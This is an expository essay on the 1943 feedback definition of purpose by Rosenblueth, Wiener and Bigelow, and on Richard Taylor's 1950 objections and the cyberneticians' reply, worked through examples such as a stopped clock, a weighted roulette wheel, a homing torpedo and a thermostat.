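# Richard Taylor's 1950 objections to the feedback definition of purpose, and the cyberneticians' reply

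## What was the feedback definition of purpose, and how did it come to be disputed?

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed the feedback definition of purpose, an account of goal-directed behavior in both animals and machines. It counts a thing's behavior as purposeful when the behavior stands in a certain outward relation to a goal, whatever the thing is made of and whether or not it has a mind. The paper uses the word "teleological" for a narrower class of purposeful behavior that works by negative feedback, in which the thing's distance from its goal affects its behavior in a way that reduces that distance. Examples include a cat chasing a mouse and a torpedo homing on a ship.

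The seven-page essay appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Nahas (2025) estimates in *Organisms as Agents* that it is now the most cited modern work on teleology, the traditional name for the study of purposes and ends. In October 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked it in the same journal, and Rosenblueth and Wiener answered.

### A question from anti-aircraft gunnery

Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, where he ran monthly dinner meetings on scientific method. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regularly attended. Julian Bigelow, an engineer, worked with Wiener on the war project that led to the essay.

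Wiener recounts in *Cybernetics* (1948) that airplanes had become so fast, compared with the shells fired at them, that a gunner had to aim at the place where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow worked on apparatus to predict that place. Because a man usually pointed the gun and another man flew the plane, the mathematics of the whole system had to include some description of how people steer and aim.

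They answered that people use what control engineers call feedback. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. Nobody except perhaps an anatomist knows which muscles this takes, and nobody wills them to contract one by one. A person wills to pick up the pencil, and the amount by which it is not yet picked up then shrinks at each stage. For this, the nervous system needs continuous information, from the eye or from the muscles and joints, about how much of the action remains.

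Engineers also knew that feedback can go wrong. If a ship's steering engine corrects too sharply, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism swings wildly until it breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they try to do something like pick up a pencil, and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth replied at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, and that it often goes with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

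Wiener called this a "most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis. It is decent evidence about how some voluntary movements work, but much weaker evidence about what purpose is, since the patient whose hand shakes on the way to the glass presumably wants the water as much as anyone else.

### The definitions of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues began by distinguishing two methods of studying an object. The behavioristic method studies the object's output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output depends on its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object. This method leaves out the object's internal structure and organization, which the functional method studies.

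The functional and behavioristic methods can give very different pictures of the same pair of things. A functional comparison shows a deep difference between the eye and a television receiver. The eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working simultaneously, while the receiver handles one point after another, at about 20 million a second. The behavioristic method attracted the authors because, they held, it puts machines and organisms in the same broad classes. Nahas traces the approach to Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, philosophers whose teaching Wiener had attended at Harvard and who had already treated purpose as a feature of behavior, though Nahas grants that the evidence of direct influence is limited.

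The definitions then run from wide to narrow, starting with behavior, which is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, remarked in a footnote that by this definition a static object "behaves" if other things move around it, so that a milestone behaves whenever a cart goes past. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew that the term was too broad to be useful by itself and meant to narrow it by classification.

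Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided behavior into active and passive. Behavior is active when the object supplies the energy in its output, and passive when that energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides active behavior into purposeful and purposeless (or random), and the dispute centers on its definition of purposeful behavior. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, a phrase that later caused trouble. A goal is a "final condition" in which the thing that behaves has come into "a definite correlation", in space or time, with some other thing or event. For a torpedo, the final condition would be contact with the ship. Taylor pointed out that the paper uses "correlation" only once and never defines it, so he took it in its everyday sense, in which two things are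 correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. That makes the definition very permissive, because any two things stand in some relation.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defends keeping the concept of purpose on the ground that purpose is a "physiological fact" about voluntary action. When we lift a glass of water to the mouth, we select the purpose, and the movements follow automatically. The paper uses this to explain why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement: an experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain activates the outgoing nerve pathways without activating a purpose. This argument fits poorly with the paper's behavioristic method, because it starts from what a person is aware of selecting, and an observer who records only inputs and outputs has no access to that awareness.

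The authors also wanted to block the common view that all machines are purposeful, and they gave three counterexamples:

- A roulette wheel, whose designers built it precisely to have no purpose in its movement.
- A clock, which someone designed for a purpose and which runs in an orderly way, but which has no specific final condition toward which it moves.
- A gun, which a person may use for a definite purpose, but which fires just as well at random, so that reaching a goal is not intrinsic to its performance.

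They contrasted these with the torpedo that has a target-seeking mechanism. Such machines, which engineers called servomechanisms, were in their view "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that the purpose belongs to the machine's own performance and not merely to whoever built or fired it. Rosenblueth and colleagues then left their definition of purposeful behavior open to criticism by conceding that it was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", though they said the concept was useful and worth keeping.

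### How negative feedback works

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behavior into behavior with feedback and behavior without it. In the loosest engineering sense, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input. If the returning signal adds to the original one, the feedback is positive. The paper is concerned with negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the object and its goal controls what the object does next in a way that reduces the error.

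If a torpedo points 16 degrees to the right of its target, and its steering removes half of the remaining error each second, the error runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. More generally, if *e* is the present error and *k* is the share the steering removes each second, the error one second later is (1 − *k*)*e*, so *k* determines how the error changes. In the table, a minus sign means that the torpedo now points to the left of the target.

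| Correction *k* | Error in degrees, second by second | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Smooth approach |
| 1.5 | 16, −8, 4, −2, 1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | 16, −24, 36, −54, 81 | Swings ever more widely and misses |
| 0 | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | No feedback |
| −0.5 | 16, 24, 36, 54, 81 | Positive feedback, error grows |

With *k* at 2.5, the torpedo's swings grow, roughly like those of the patient with purpose tremor. In real machines, the same pattern usually comes from delay or poor damping rather than a badly chosen constant.

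A torpedo without feedback will hit the ship just as surely as one that steers, if it is aimed correctly and nothing disturbs it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed behavior like this as purposeful but non-teleological. Their examples were a machine set to run into a lamp although it is insensitive to light, and a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that no nerve impulse could get from its eye to its brain and out to its muscles in time to change the movement. Confusingly, they also wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback.

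"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divided feedback behavior into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba's behavior is non-predictive because it merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggested that much of the difference between people and other mammals might lie in the higher orders of prediction that people can manage.

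Taylor did not object to feedback as engineering. He paraphrased it as the effects of an object's behavior acting back on the object "to oppose whatever it is doing". He presented this as the same idea, but it differs slightly from the 1943 wording, which mentions a goal. If one can describe the mechanism fully without mentioning a goal, showing that it has one takes a further argument.

### Two claims that readers often merge

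The essay makes two claims that are open to attack, and the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" help to separate them. A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A, and sufficient for B if A never occurs without B. Having four equal sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a rhombus that isn't a square also has four equal sides. A definition must supply conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. One can therefore refute a definition of purpose by finding either something that meets the conditions but has no purpose, which shows that they are not sufficient, or something that has a purpose but doesn't meet them, which shows that they are not necessary.

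Behavior is purposeful, on this definition, if and only if it is active and directed to a final condition of the kind described above. The definition does not specify a mechanism, nor does it require that the behavior reach the condition. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" allows for failure in its example of the cerebellar patient, who spills the water and leaves the purpose unfulfilled. But if the condition never comes about, it is unclear what in the outward behavior makes it directed to that condition. When the condition is reached, there is at least something to observe, and much of the argument in 1950 concerned whether reaching it is enough to make behavior purposeful.

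Under the feedback definition, purposeful behavior is teleological if and only if negative feedback controls it. If this only stipulates how a word will be used, it cannot be false, since anyone may give a technical term a restricted meaning, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" openly restricts this one. The claim is worth disputing only if "teleological" keeps its ordinary sense, so that calling a torpedo teleological implies that the torpedo has an end of its own, as the person who launched it does.

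Readers began early on to treat purposeful and teleological behavior as the same thing. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in the same circle, summed up the essay as showing that negative feedback controls "purposeful, or teleological" behavior, as if the words were interchangeable. A generation later, in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, the Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi (1969) took negative feedback to be the essay's criterion of purposeful behavior in general. The essay's loosely worded sentence about all purpose requiring feedback lends support to this reading.

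Merging the claims would make the snake's strike a counterexample to the theory, although "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" offers it as an example. Taylor did not merge them. He noted that the paper reserves "teleological" for purposeful objects controlled by negative feedback.

The definition of teleology depends on the definition of purpose, however. The 1943 essay explains negative feedback in terms of error "with reference to a relatively specific goal", and its only account of a goal is the final condition in the definition of purpose. But one could give up the feedback classification entirely and still hold that purpose is outward direction to a final condition.

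### Purpose without causes in the future

Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "teleology" even though they had a suitable engineering term in "negative feedback". Scientists distrusted "teleology" because it seemed to put causes after their effects. If someone explains a cat's running by the capture of the mouse, the capture comes after the running it is supposed to explain, and may never happen. Rosenblueth and colleagues agreed that this was a good reason to reject such future causes, which philosophers call final causes. But they objected that people had also rejected the concept of purpose, which they thought was necessary for understanding certain kinds of behavior.

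Feedback seemed to allow for purpose without a later event causing an earlier one. When the torpedo is 8 degrees off course, its error at that moment turns the rudder. The later collision with the ship does not cause the turn. If the torpedo runs out of fuel and never arrives, every earlier turn of the rudder still has the same explanation. The authors said that teleology in this sense is opposed to non-teleology, not to determinism, and that a fully deterministic machine can be teleological.

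This much seems right and is probably the most durable part of the essay. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also declares purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas finds this very odd, since the essay needed only to deny that a goal causes what comes before it. He considers three readings. The essay may be contrasting ordinary one-way causation with the circular causation in feedback loops, but then the remark should have covered only teleological behavior, not purposeful behavior in general. It may mean that talk of purpose describes behavior without explaining it. Or it may mean that causes belong to the functional study of an object's internal workings and purposes to the behavioristic study of how it interacts with its surroundings, so that a "future cause" confuses two kinds of inquiry. Nahas prefers the third reading, and the essay's last sentence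 supports him by contrasting causality, as a "functional relationship", with teleology, which is concerned with behavior.

### The exchange of October 1950

The 1943 essay might have stayed a curiosity without the success of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Wiener and his colleagues had coined the word in 1947, from the Greek for "steersman", to name the whole study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the book's introduction, Wiener described the essay as a "statement of program for a large body of experimental work". Taylor, then at Brown University, quoted that passage at the start of his criticism to explain why he was returning to a seven-year-old paper. He wrote that its suggestions had acquired an importance that was not apparent when it came out, because growing numbers of scientists and laymen were taking up cybernetics.

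The contents page of the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science lists three papers in a row: Taylor's criticism at page 310, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener at 318, and a rejoinder by Taylor at 327. Each side must have seen the other's text before the issue went to press. Bigelow took no part. The editor, C. West Churchman, was also involved in the dispute, since Nahas lists a 1950 paper by Churchman and Russell Ackoff among the early critiques of cybernetics.

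Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that there was hardly anything in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". He objected to their criteria for telling purposeful from non-purposeful behavior, their definition of behavior, their use of "correlation", their treatment of the vague as opposed to the general, and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They criticized him for never saying what he took purpose to be, which he did in his rejoinder. Feedback itself was hardly in dispute. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both camps accepted the concept more or less on intuition, and that Taylor and later critics mainly attacked the behavioristic assumptions and the word "teleological".

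Taylor raised three main objections. First, the definition counts too many things as purposeful. In the examples Nahas reports, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day would count, and so would a roulette wheel once someone had put a weight in it. Second, Taylor argued that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate object, even a self-correcting torpedo, without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Third, people can pursue things that are absent or do not exist, so purpose cannot consist in a relation between behavior and some object in the world.

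## Can a stopped clock or a weighted roulette wheel have a purpose?

Taylor argued that the 1943 definition is not sufficient for purpose because it covers too much. His counterexamples were machines that Rosenblueth and colleagues had listed as purposeless, with small changes. A clock would meet the definition once it broke, as would a roulette wheel weighted with a piece of lead.

### The clock that stops at midnight

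The clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Day, as Nahas reports the case, seems to meet the definition's conditions one after another:

1. The clock behaves, since its hands move.
2. Its behavior is active, since the energy comes from its own spring. Somebody wound the spring, but the definition allows an active object to store energy that it received earlier.
3. It reaches a final condition when the hands stop and stay where they are.
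4. That condition has a definite correlation in time with another event, the start of the new year.

The only remaining question is whether the clock's behavior was "directed" to this condition. The 1943 paper doesn't explain the word. If a goal is simply a final condition of this kind, the clock has reached a goal.

This result is absurd. A working clock counted as purposeless because it has no final condition, but a broken clock has one, so it would gain a purpose by failing to do what its maker built it to do. Whether its ticking on December 30 was purposeful would also depend on whether a part snapped two days later.

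The date makes the coincidence vivid, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A clock that stops at 3:47 on a Tuesday also stops at the same moment as something else happens, perhaps a door closing down the street. If the clock that stops at midnight has a purpose, so does every clock that stops and every candle that burns out.

In a footnote, Taylor mentioned a stricter meaning of "correlation," in which two kinds of thing constantly accompany each other, as the two hands of a clock do. He used the everyday sense instead, adding that the stricter one would not alter the 1943 argument. But the stricter sense would have damaged his own argument, because clocks do not regularly break down at New Year. One breakdown at midnight is therefore not a constant relation between kinds of event. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have excluded the clock by requiring a constant correlation, though they would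 then have had to explain how a person can have a purpose in doing something that nobody has done before.

The word "final" is also ambiguous, since it can describe what comes last in time or what something aims at. The breakdown is final only in the first sense, and even that depends on when the observer stops watching, because someone may repair the clock on January 2. A torpedo doesn't remain in contact with its target ship either, since it explodes when it gets there.

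In her exposition of the cyberneticians' view, Rózsahegyi argues that when a wall clock stops at 11, that position of the hands is not a goal. It makes no difference to understanding how the clock ran before, so it is external to the clock's working. On her reading, a real goal has to belong to the thing's internal organization.

This is a sensible way to clarify the word "directed", and it fits the 1943 remark that hitting a target is not "intrinsic to the performance" of a gun. But it conflicts with the behavioristic method, because Rosenblueth and colleagues could not consistently examine the clock's mechanism to show that it has no purpose while ignoring the torpedo's mechanism.

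### The wheel with a weight in it

Taylor's other counterexample is a weighted roulette wheel. The example is easier to picture with the wheel upright on a wall, below a pointer, because the weight makes no difference if the wheel is perfectly level. However hard someone spins it, the wheel slows, rocks back and forth, and stops with its heavy side at the bottom and the same number under the pointer.

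That is a final condition in which the wheel has a definite correlation in space with the pointer. It even satisfies the stricter sense of "correlation", because it happens on every spin, so in this respect the wheel is a better counterexample than the clock.

It seems absurd that a lump of lead could give a roulette wheel a purpose. Whoever hid the lead there presumably had a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues were looking for purposes that belong to a machine's own performance. A wheel that settles heavy side down seems no more purposeful than a stone that rolls to the foot of a hill.

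Strictly speaking, though, the weighted wheel does not meet the 1943 definition, under which only active behavior can be purposeful. The wheel is passive, like a thrown stone, because its energy comes from the hand that spins it and from gravity. The 1943 paper had confused matters by offering the roulette wheel as an example of purposelessness. It classed purposeless behavior as active too, so a passive wheel should not have appeared in either category.

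Rosenblueth and Wiener could therefore have answered that the weighted wheel is passive and so cannot be purposeful. Instead they changed the classification.

### Passive behavior with a purpose

Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme in their reply to include passive purposeful behavior. Their examples included the movement of a compass needle and that of Taylor's weighted roulette wheel, which they thus accepted as purposeful.

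There was good reason to revise the original scheme, whatever one thinks of the roulette wheel. The scheme counted only active behavior as purposeful and classed a bird's soaring as passive, so a vulture gliding on the wind toward a carcass would have no purpose, but would have one if it flapped its wings. That definition is too narrow, because where a thing gets its energy has little to do with whether it has a goal.

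But the requirement had also excluded many trivial cases. Taylor's point about static objects was harmless in the original scheme, because a milestone supplies no energy and so its behavior cannot be purposeful. Once passive behavior can be purposeful, that reason no longer excludes the milestone. When a cart draws up beside it and stops, the milestone has changed with respect to its surroundings and ended in a definite spatial relation to the cart. Only the unexplained word "directed" still excludes it.

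Rosenblueth and Wiener granted that the weighted wheel belongs in the purposeful class, but denied that it lacks a purpose. This is a fair answer to Taylor's counterexample if "purposeful" is a technical term for a class of outward behavior. A weighted wheel behaves differently from a fair one, and the revised classification marks the difference. On a behavioristic view, it would also be arbitrary to deny the wheel a purpose just because a piece of lead is simpler than a torpedo's steering gear.

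The 1943 paper, however, based the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity, as when someone lifts a glass of water, and a wheel has no such awareness. If the wheel and the drinker are purposeful in the same sense, that sense can't include much beyond a tendency to end up in a certain place. The reply works as a defense of a classification, but it concedes most of Taylor's argument if the definition is meant to capture what people ordinarily mean by "purpose."

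### The needle and the ball in the bowl

The compass needle behaves in mathematically the same way as the wheel and a ball rolling to the bottom of a round bowl. It may seem a more persuasive case than the wheel because people naturally describe it as seeking north.

Let *θ* be the angle between a thing's present position and its resting position. All three obey, to a good approximation, an equation of this form:

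*I* × (angular acceleration) = −*K* sin *θ* − *c* × (angular velocity)

Here *I* measures how hard the thing is to turn, *K* is the strength of the pull toward the resting position, and *c* is the amount of friction. The first term on the right is the pull back toward *θ* = 0. The second is the friction, which slows the thing so that it eventually comes to rest there. The three cases differ in where the pull comes from.

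| Thing | Resting position (*θ* = 0) | What makes up *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Compass needle | Pointing to magnetic north | Magnetic strength of the needle × horizontal strength of the earth's field |
| Weighted wheel | Weight at the bottom | Weight of the lead × its distance from the axle |
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the lowest point | Weight of the ball × radius of its path |

Anyone who calls the needle purposeful because of its outward behavior should therefore say the same of the ball, and of pendulums, hanging lamps, and anything else that settles into a stable resting position.

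The fact that travelers use compasses does not distinguish the needle from the ball. Soldiers use guns, and the 1943 paper did not accept use as a reason for calling a gun's behavior purposeful. The needle's manufacture does not distinguish it either, since a natural piece of lodestone on a thread will also turn toward north. The needle does respond to something far larger than itself and mostly out of sight, but so does the ball, which responds to the mass of the earth.

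In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Ralph Barton Perry, who had taught Wiener, offered an explanation of why resting states look like goals. We say that a slowing body "tends" to rest, and rest stands out from the earlier phases of the motion because it is the complete absence of motion. But there is no reason to think that rest comes about differently from the other phases. Perry argued that the body's earlier movement no more happens for the sake of the moment of rest than for any other later moment.

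This argument works well against the clock example. Midnight on New Year's Day stands out to people who keep calendars, but the gears wore down just as they would have before any other stopping time. In his rejoinder, Taylor cited C. A. Mace for the related point that one can plausibly call any actual outcome the goal.

Perry's slowing body is less like the needle, however. Where a puck stops on a table depends on how hard someone pushes it, whereas the needle stops at north from almost any starting position. An observer can discover this about the needle by watching it more than once, without opening the compass.

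### What one outcome can show

Suppose a roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and someone has either left it fair or fixed it so that it always stops at the same number. Nobody knows which, and if the wheel is fixed, each number is equally likely to be the one chosen. The wheel stops at 17.

A fair wheel has a 1 in 37 chance of stopping at 17. If someone has fixed the wheel, the chance that they chose 17 is also 1 in 37. The spin is therefore no evidence about whether the wheel is fixed, even though a wheel fixed to stop at 17 would give the same result.

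Now the wheel stops at 17 again. The probability of two 17s in a row is 1 in 1,369 on a fair wheel and still 1 in 37 on a fixed one, so two 17s are 37 times more probable if the wheel is fixed. Three in a row are 1,369 times more probable. Only the spins after the first test whether the wheel is fixed at 17, because we picked out that number after seeing the first spin.

Taylor's clock provides only one observation, like a single spin of a roulette wheel. Midnight looks like a possible goal because that is when the clock stopped. To find out more, someone would have to repair the clock, wind it, and see whether it stopped again at the next New Year. If it did this every year, whatever people did to it in the meantime, they would have reason to look for a mechanism.

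Returning to the same result after a disturbance is much better evidence of direction toward an end than any number of undisturbed successes, because it shows that the outcome does not depend on one particular starting position. A gun clamped in a vise will hit the same spot repeatedly, but this shows only that the same causes have the same effects. If someone knocks the barrel to the left, every later shot lands to the left, whereas a compass needle pushed to the left swings back.

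Rosenblueth and Wiener could have used this test to say what "directed" means. It requires no knowledge of a thing's internal structure, and it separates the midnight clock from the needle and the weighted wheel. Later philosophers built their theories around a broader version, which they called plasticity. But the ball in the bowl also passes the test, so return after disturbance is not sufficient for purpose. It isn't clearly necessary either. The snake in the 1943 paper strikes too fast to correct its movement, so it misses if the frog jumps aside in time. An observer would have to watch several strikes, at frogs in different places, to see that the snake adjusts its aim.

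## Does a machine that corrects its own errors have a purpose?

A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, and a house with a thermostat returns to 20 degrees after someone leaves a window open. If the ball has no purpose, returning to an earlier state isn't enough to show that the thermostat has one. Rosenblueth and Wiener had a stronger case here than with the roulette wheel, because a thermostat works differently from a ball. Taylor objected that this difference still doesn't give the machine a goal of its own.

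### What feedback adds

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry explained the difference with a candle. A gust of wind bends the flame, and the flame straightens when the gust stops. Perry denied that the flame corrects anything, because the original causes continue to act once the disturbance ends. A thermostat, by contrast, starts a mechanism that counteracts the disturbance while it is still happening.

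Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 degrees outside, a heater running at 4 kilowatts keeps the house at 20 degrees, because 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. Then the air outside gets colder for a while before returning to 0 degrees.

| Heater | 0° outside | −10° outside | 0° outside again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 kW, house at 20° | 4 kW, house at 10° | 4 kW, house at 20° |
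| With thermostat | 4 kW, house at 20° | 6 kW, house at 20° | 4 kW, house at 20° |

Both houses end up where they began, so someone who visited only before and after the cold spell could not tell them apart. During it, the first house is like the candle flame and the second burns more fuel to make up for the weather. (A real thermostat switches the heater on and off, so these figures are averages.)

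Perry wrote this pattern as *E* + *R* = *C*, where *E* is the action of the environment, *R* is the response, and *C* is a result that stays constant. He added that the responding thing must have its own reserve of energy, which the disturbance releases. The ball in the bowl has no such reserve, so if you hold a finger against it, it rests partway up the side until you remove the finger. An ordinary clock does not qualify either, because it only runs down. Perry thought that a clock that tightened its own spring whenever the spring ran low would resemble an organism in this respect.

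Things with negative feedback form a real class. But Rosenblueth and colleagues defined negative feedback in terms of a goal, so to test their account fairly, we have to describe the machine in terms of its floats, valves and switches, and then ask what makes one of its states the goal.

### Machines that reach the wrong end

Taylor thought nobody could say whether an inanimate object has a purpose without tacitly relying on human purposes. The difficulty is easiest to see when a machine malfunctions, even one as simple as a toilet tank.

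The toilet tank is the first example in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control. When the water level falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water comes in and lifts the float, which closes the valve. Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, used much the same arrangement in the third century BC to keep a water clock running evenly. Most modern tanks have a line inside that marks the best level for flushing, and adjusting the float changes the actual level.

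Suppose a plumber adjusts the float badly, so the water always stops an inch above the line. If you scoop out a cupful, the tank refills to the same level. Has the tank missed its goal?

If the tank's goal is whatever level it settles at, it can never miss, which is the same problem the stopped clock raised. If the goal is the line, the tank has missed by an inch. But the float and valve do not depend on the line and would work the same if someone scrubbed it off. The line matters because a manufacturer put it there to show how much water people need. Anyone who calls the extra inch an error is therefore judging the tank by a human purpose.

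A cybernetician can escape this dilemma, at least partly, by saying that the goal is the water level at which this float closes this valve, which engineers call a set point. The set point is a fact about the tank, whatever the plumber had in mind, so we can say that the tank has failed to reach it without mentioning what anybody wanted. For example, if a crack lets water out faster than the wide-open valve lets it in, the level stays below the set point.

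This is a good answer, but it doesn't fit well with the behavioristic method. Suppose grit jams the valve open. The water rises to the overflow pipe and stays there, because the pipe carries away whatever comes in. The level returns to that height whether you scoop out a cupful or pour in a bucketful. The broken tank keeps to the overflow level about as reliably as it once kept to the set point. It even opposes its own changes, as Taylor's loose paraphrase of negative feedback requires, since the water drains faster the higher it stands above the rim of the pipe.

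An observer who records only the water level in the tank has no reason to call the level before the valve jams the goal and the level afterward a breakdown. Someone who lifts the lid can see that the float no longer controls the valve, but not that it ought to. A strict behaviorist could accept this and say that the tank has acquired a new goal. That would mean a jammed valve is never a malfunction from the tank's point of view, and most people would take that as a sign that the tank has no point of view.

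Homing torpedoes raise the same problem. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers, and Allied ships towed noisemakers behind them as decoys. When a torpedo ran into a decoy, its steering had worked exactly as it did on a successful run, but the crew had missed their target. A defender of set points can say that the torpedo's goal was always the source of the noise, and that it reached it. But then the torpedo was never directed toward ships, and calling it target-seeking attributed the crew's target to the torpedo.

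A gunner who fires at a decoy believes that it is a ship, so the shot is a mistake by the gunner's own standard. It is less clear whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake in this sense, and recent accounts of error in living systems try to explain how an animal could be wrong without having beliefs about flies. The torpedo doesn't seem to have any standard of its own by which it could be wrong.

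### The car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down." They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behavior whether a human drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

In one version of the chase, the driver sees the man run to the left and turns the wheel to the left. In the other, a sensor registers the man's change of direction and a motor turns the wheel by the same amount. The man has to predict where the car will go next, and he makes the same predictions in both cases. If he can escape one car by jumping behind a tree, he can escape the other that way too, so learning that the second car had no driver would not help him.

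This argument is strong for a scientist who wants to classify movements by their outward relation to a target, because such a scientist has no reason to put the two cars in different classes. It would also be hard to claim that an onlooker can see a purpose in the first car's movements but not in the second car's identical ones.

However, the example does not show that the second car has a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked about "our analysis of the behavior," and their description of the case already included the purpose. When a person drives, the purpose belongs to the driver. When sensors and motors steer, it seems to belong to whoever built the car or sent it out. In both versions, nobody found out whose purpose it was by analyzing how the car moved.

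The relevant comparison is between the driver and the equipment that replaces the driver. The example shows that the equipment has the driver's purpose only if we also assume that things that behave alike have the same purposes, which is the assumption Taylor disputed. Without that assumption, the example shows only that the same behavior deserves the same behavioral analysis, which Taylor had no need to deny.

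The premise has some merit, since we can't look into other people's minds and usually work out what they want from what they do. It may therefore seem unfair to ask more of a machine. But evidence for a thing can exist without the thing, as when a theater's smoke machine makes smoke without a fire. Behavior is good evidence of purpose in people partly because we already know that people want things. Taylor also noted in his rejoinder that a man does not have to observe his own behavior to find out what his purpose is.

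Later work on simulated organisms gives another way to doubt the premise. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compared two kinds of artificial organism with small neural networks for brains, both evolved in the same simple environment. In one kind, signals passed through the network in only one direction. In the other, the elements constrained one another and formed an integrated group. Both kinds were equally fit, but by her analysis only the integrated network was a causally autonomous entity, distinct from the influences around it. She concluded that to judge whether goals mean anything to a system, we need to understand what the system is rather than what it does.

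The cybernetic criterion would not separate these organisms, because negative feedback can run through the outside world. An organism's movement changes what it senses next, even if all the signals inside it travel one way. Still, Albantakis's comparison falls far short of refuting the cyberneticians by experiment. Two organisms can be equally fit but move differently, and the conclusion about goals depends on accepting her account of autonomy. Her comparison does give a reason to deny that behavior settles whether a system has a purpose. That reason is based on the system's wiring, so it does not assume that purposes require a human mind.

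### The thermostat before cybernetics

In his rejoinder, Taylor also questioned how new the feedback definition was. He pointed out that Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years before, and had even used the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as examples. The governor, which James Watt introduced in 1788, has two metal balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and reduce the flow of steam, and when it slows down, they drop and let more through.

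Like the cyberneticians, Perry wanted to study purpose as an objective phenomenon. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he saw no absolute reason not to describe a thermostat in terms of purpose. He thought it would not be nonsense to call the temperature on its dial good and an open window bad. But he considered it more useful to keep such words for adjustment that can itself be modified, since a thermostat's response does not happen because of its result.

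He meant roughly that a response can lead to a result without occurring because of it. When the room cools, a strip of metal bends and closes a switch, and the furnace comes on. The rule *E* + *R* = *C* correctly describes how this turns out, but the strip bends because of the cold, and would bend whatever happened afterward. Perry argued that for the response to occur because of its result, it would have to occur when it led to that result and not otherwise.

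One can test whether a thermostat has a purpose by breaking the connection between the furnace and the room. If someone reroutes the pipes so that the furnace heats the street, the room gets colder and the thermostat keeps the furnace running all night. A person shoveling coal to keep warm would eventually notice that it wasn't working and stop.

A cybernetician could add a second mechanism that shuts off the furnace if the room fails to warm up within an hour, so that the machine gives up as the person does. Perry would presumably have called this mechanism automatic too, since it responds to a signal by a fixed rule. He took the same view of much more elaborate cases. A bird that flies south in autumn responds to the first cool days and so avoids a winter that has not yet arrived, and Perry held that natural selection could explain this just as it explains a simple reflex. He would therefore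 not have accepted the ability to predict, which the 1943 paper used to rank the higher kinds of purposeful behavior, as enough to show purpose.

Perry drew the line between fixed and modifiable adjustment, and looked for purpose in the capacity to learn. On that view a thermostat lacks purpose, but a machine that changed its responses in light of their results might have one. His standard can therefore be met, though it can seem impossible if every added mechanism is only more automatism, since a brain may then fail the test along with the furnace. Taylor could cite Perry against the claim that self-regulation is sufficient for purpose, but less easily against the idea that a machine could have a purpose.

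He also cited an early paper by the psychologist Stevenson Smith, "Regulation in Behavior" (1914), which described many such cases but, Taylor said, never connected them with purpose. In *Experiments in Educability*, a thesis abstract that includes an essay with the same title as the paper, Smith gives several examples of what he calls "auto-adjustment" in machinery. A floating ball cuts off a pump when the tank is full. When a gust tips an airplane, a pendulum swings to one side and releases air pressure that tilts the wing tip and levels the plane. An electric sterilizer has a plug of soft metal that melts if the water runs out, breaking the circuit before the heat can do any damage.

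Taylor's remark about Smith needs some qualification, at least judging by the essay as printed in the thesis. The essay begins with a statistical report that young mothers had mostly girls and older mothers mostly boys. If this were a law, Smith reasoned, a shortage of women would correct itself, because girls would marry younger and then have more daughters. He didn't know whether later results had confirmed the pattern, but he said the "purpose which such a process serves" was clear. Nobody designed this process, and no bride marries young to balance the population. Smith probably meant only that the process has a useful effect.

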